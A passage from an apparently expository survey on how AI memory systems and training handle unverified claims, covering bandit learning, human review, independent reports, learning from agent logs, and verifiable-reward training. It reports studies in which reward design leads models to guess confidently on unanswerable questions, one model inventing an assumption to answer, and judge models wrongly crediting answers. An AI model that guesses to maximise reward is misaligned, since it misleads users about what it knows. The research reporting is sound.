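A missing outcome therefore has to be left blank, and *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* describes what happens when a system fills it in. The system tries to learn which settings work best for searching its memory. For each setting, it keeps two numbers, *α* and *β*, and estimates the chance of success as *α*/(*α* + *β*). A result with a score *r* between 0 and 1 adds *r* to *α* and 1 − *r* to *β*. When no outcome arrived, the system used to enter a score of ½.

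Neutral scores leave the estimate at ½ but increase both of the numbers behind it, so the system becomes more confident that the setting is average. If both numbers start at 1, one real success moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.667. After 200 neutral scores, the same success moves it only to 0.5025. After 5,657 uses, all 459 settings in the developers' own stores still had an estimate of exactly ½.

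The developers changed the software so that a use without an outcome changes neither number, and fixed a label mismatch that had kept real outcomes from reaching the learner. In a test with simulated activity after these changes, all 82 settings the system tried moved away from ½. None moved in a control where the agent did something unrelated to what it had found. The developers' live store had still shown no learning by late August.

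### Asking a person

The ward manager is probably the best person to check the nurse's remark, and could do so in seconds. The difficulty is the number of such questions. If a hospital's assistant collected 200 undecided remarks a day and each took two minutes, reviewing them would take nearly seven hours. Merging remarks that say the same thing and sending each question to whoever decides the matter would shorten the queue. Metales and Grabenheinrich's gate left about 180 claims per run waiting for such a review, but they did not measure how much work the review would take.

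Reviewers also need the right knowledge, and they disagree. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, had language models alter competition problems to make them unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary condition. They decided that crowd workers could not judge the results reliably, so two of the three reviewed 300 samples themselves. Their agreement was 0.519 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If each reviewer accepted about three quarters of the problems, they disagreed on roughly one in six.

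Medical judgements are no easier. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their three panel models scored about 80 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with human experts, within the range that earlier work found between human experts. A gate that relies on people still needs an estimate of its false-accept rate.

### Counting independent reports

If no single source settles a claim, several people who know about it independently might. Suppose the odds that a rule exists start even, and a nurse is ten times as likely to report a rule that exists as one that doesn't. One report raises the odds to 10 to 1, or 91%, which just reaches the threshold for a claim that would do ten times as much harm if false as good if true. An independent report from a second nurse raises the odds to 100 to 1. If both nurses heard the rule from the same colleague at handover, the second report adds nothing.

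The system therefore needs a record of how each person learned of the rule. A report from a pharmacist who received the instruction directly adds more evidence than one from a third nurse on the same shift. The assistant can also create false agreement if it shows the unconfirmed note to a colleague who then repeats the rule, because the system may count that remark as a second report. If the system logged who had seen each note, it could exclude these repeated remarks. An attacker with several accounts could still pose as several witnesses.

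The evidence on agreement comes mostly from judge models and is discouraging. In the rubric experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, yet Mahmoud and colleagues found that the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions in both models. Both gave credit for half of a two-part requirement, read unstated claims into an answer, or accepted a related idea instead of the one the rubric required. Two judges that make the same kinds of mistakes can agree on a wrong verdict. People in different jobs, who get their information by different routes, may be more independent than two models, but how much more would depend on the workplace.

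### Learning from records that nobody has labelled

An agent's record of its own work contains some evidence of what worked, even if nobody says whether the job succeeded. If a command fails and then returns the right data after a correction, the record shows which version works. *DENSE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects this kind of evidence. It divides a record into subtasks, merges repeated attempts, and keeps the steps that worked along with the output that supports them. It marks a problem as solved only when a later step shows that the agent fixed it.

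In one example, an agent has to read a sales file, write the total to one file and draw a chart in another. After two failed attempts, it writes the total and reads back the correct value, 30. It then tries three plotting tools that aren't available and never produces the chart. The notes for the next attempt include brief instructions for writing the total and a detailed description of the chart problem.

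Liu and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each agent attempted a task and then started over with some form of feedback on its first attempt. The model that wrote the DENSE notes never saw the test results. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Agent model | First attempt | Retry with its raw record | Retry with DENSE notes | Retry with the real test results |
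|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 44.6% | 38.6% | 52.4% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.4% | 63.8% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.5% | 72.3% | 75.7% | 83.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.3% | 46.1% | 50.9% | 53.9% |

The notes helped every model, while rereading the raw record made MiniMax worse. GPT-5.5 and Kimi improved further with the real test results, so the external check gave them information that the notes lacked. MiniMax and DeepSeek gained more from well-organised evidence than from knowing the outcome.

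All the retries repeated the same task, so the experiment doesn't show that the notes would help with a different one. The method could also miss the error if an agent misreads the request and then carries out the misread version without running into problems.

Such records could help with the insulin rule. Suppose an agent at the hospital enters an insulin dose, and the pharmacy's software rejects the entry until a second nurse signs. Nobody has labelled the task a success or a failure, but the rejection is evidence that the rule exists, and it doesn't come from the nurse or the model's beliefs.

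### What learning only the checkable part does to other skills

Under the strictest of these policies, a system learns only from material that a verifier has judged correct or incorrect. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does this on a large scale, so it offers some evidence about what happens to skills that the training leaves out.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the reward. They rewarded some copies for correct answers to mathematics problems or to web questions with known answers. They rewarded others with a score from a reward model, which learns from human preferences and is never given a correct answer. The last two columns give each copy's win rate against a reference model on conversational requests, judged by another model.

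| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Web questions, answer check | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
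| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

There is a strong case that reasoning skills transfer. Training on mathematics, with almost no programming, raised the code score by 24 points and greatly improved conversation. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* cites earlier findings that better reasoning helps even on tasks that don't seem to need it. But the model trained on mathematics had no earlier training as an assistant, so its scores started very low. A deployed model starts higher and would probably gain less.

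The same experiment supports the view that the model becomes uneven. With an answer check, conversation scores levelled off far below those reached with the reward model. General-Reasoner-4B, a model of the same size trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, did no better, at 30.3% and 65.0%. Mixing in chat prompts scored by the reward model recovered most of the difference without lowering the MATH500 score. But this remedy reintroduces a judge that makes its own errors, and win rates from a judge model don't show whether the answers became more accurate.

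Answer checks can also teach a model to guess. Usually a correct answer earns 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0, so a guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Song and colleagues, who had altered the competition problems, call the result a hallucination tax. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary competition mathematics and then gave them questions without an answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after it. In one altered problem, somebody erases a number from a row of consecutive numbers, and the text no longer says that the row starts at 1. A model with the usual training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

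Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, raised the same model's refusals from 8% to 85%. On factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live, refusals rose from 9% to 99%. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%, and the smallest model hardly changed until 30% of the problems were unanswerable. The factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so it can't show whether the model would also refuse questions whose answers it knows.

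The reward for abstaining seems to matter more than the kind of checker. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) compared two reward schemes that scored correct answers 2 and wrong answers −3. When abstaining also scored −3, models guessed more as the questions became less familiar. When abstaining scored 0, they abstained more instead, since answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above 60%. Chen and colleagues' retrieval-based reward gave a model nothing to gain from doubtful claims, and the model likewise learned to withhold what it wasn't sure of. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding efficient reasoning also improves abstention.

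The undecided candidates could supply some of this training. While the nurse's remark is still undecided, the system could ask the model how many nurses must check an insulin dose and reward it for answering that the number isn't on the hospital's pages. Unlike the altered competition problems, which will never have an answer, this question may have one next week if the hospital publishes its rule. A refusal trained into the weights would then be out of date, so the system would have to train the model on how to handle that kind of question and leave the insulin rule itself to the store.
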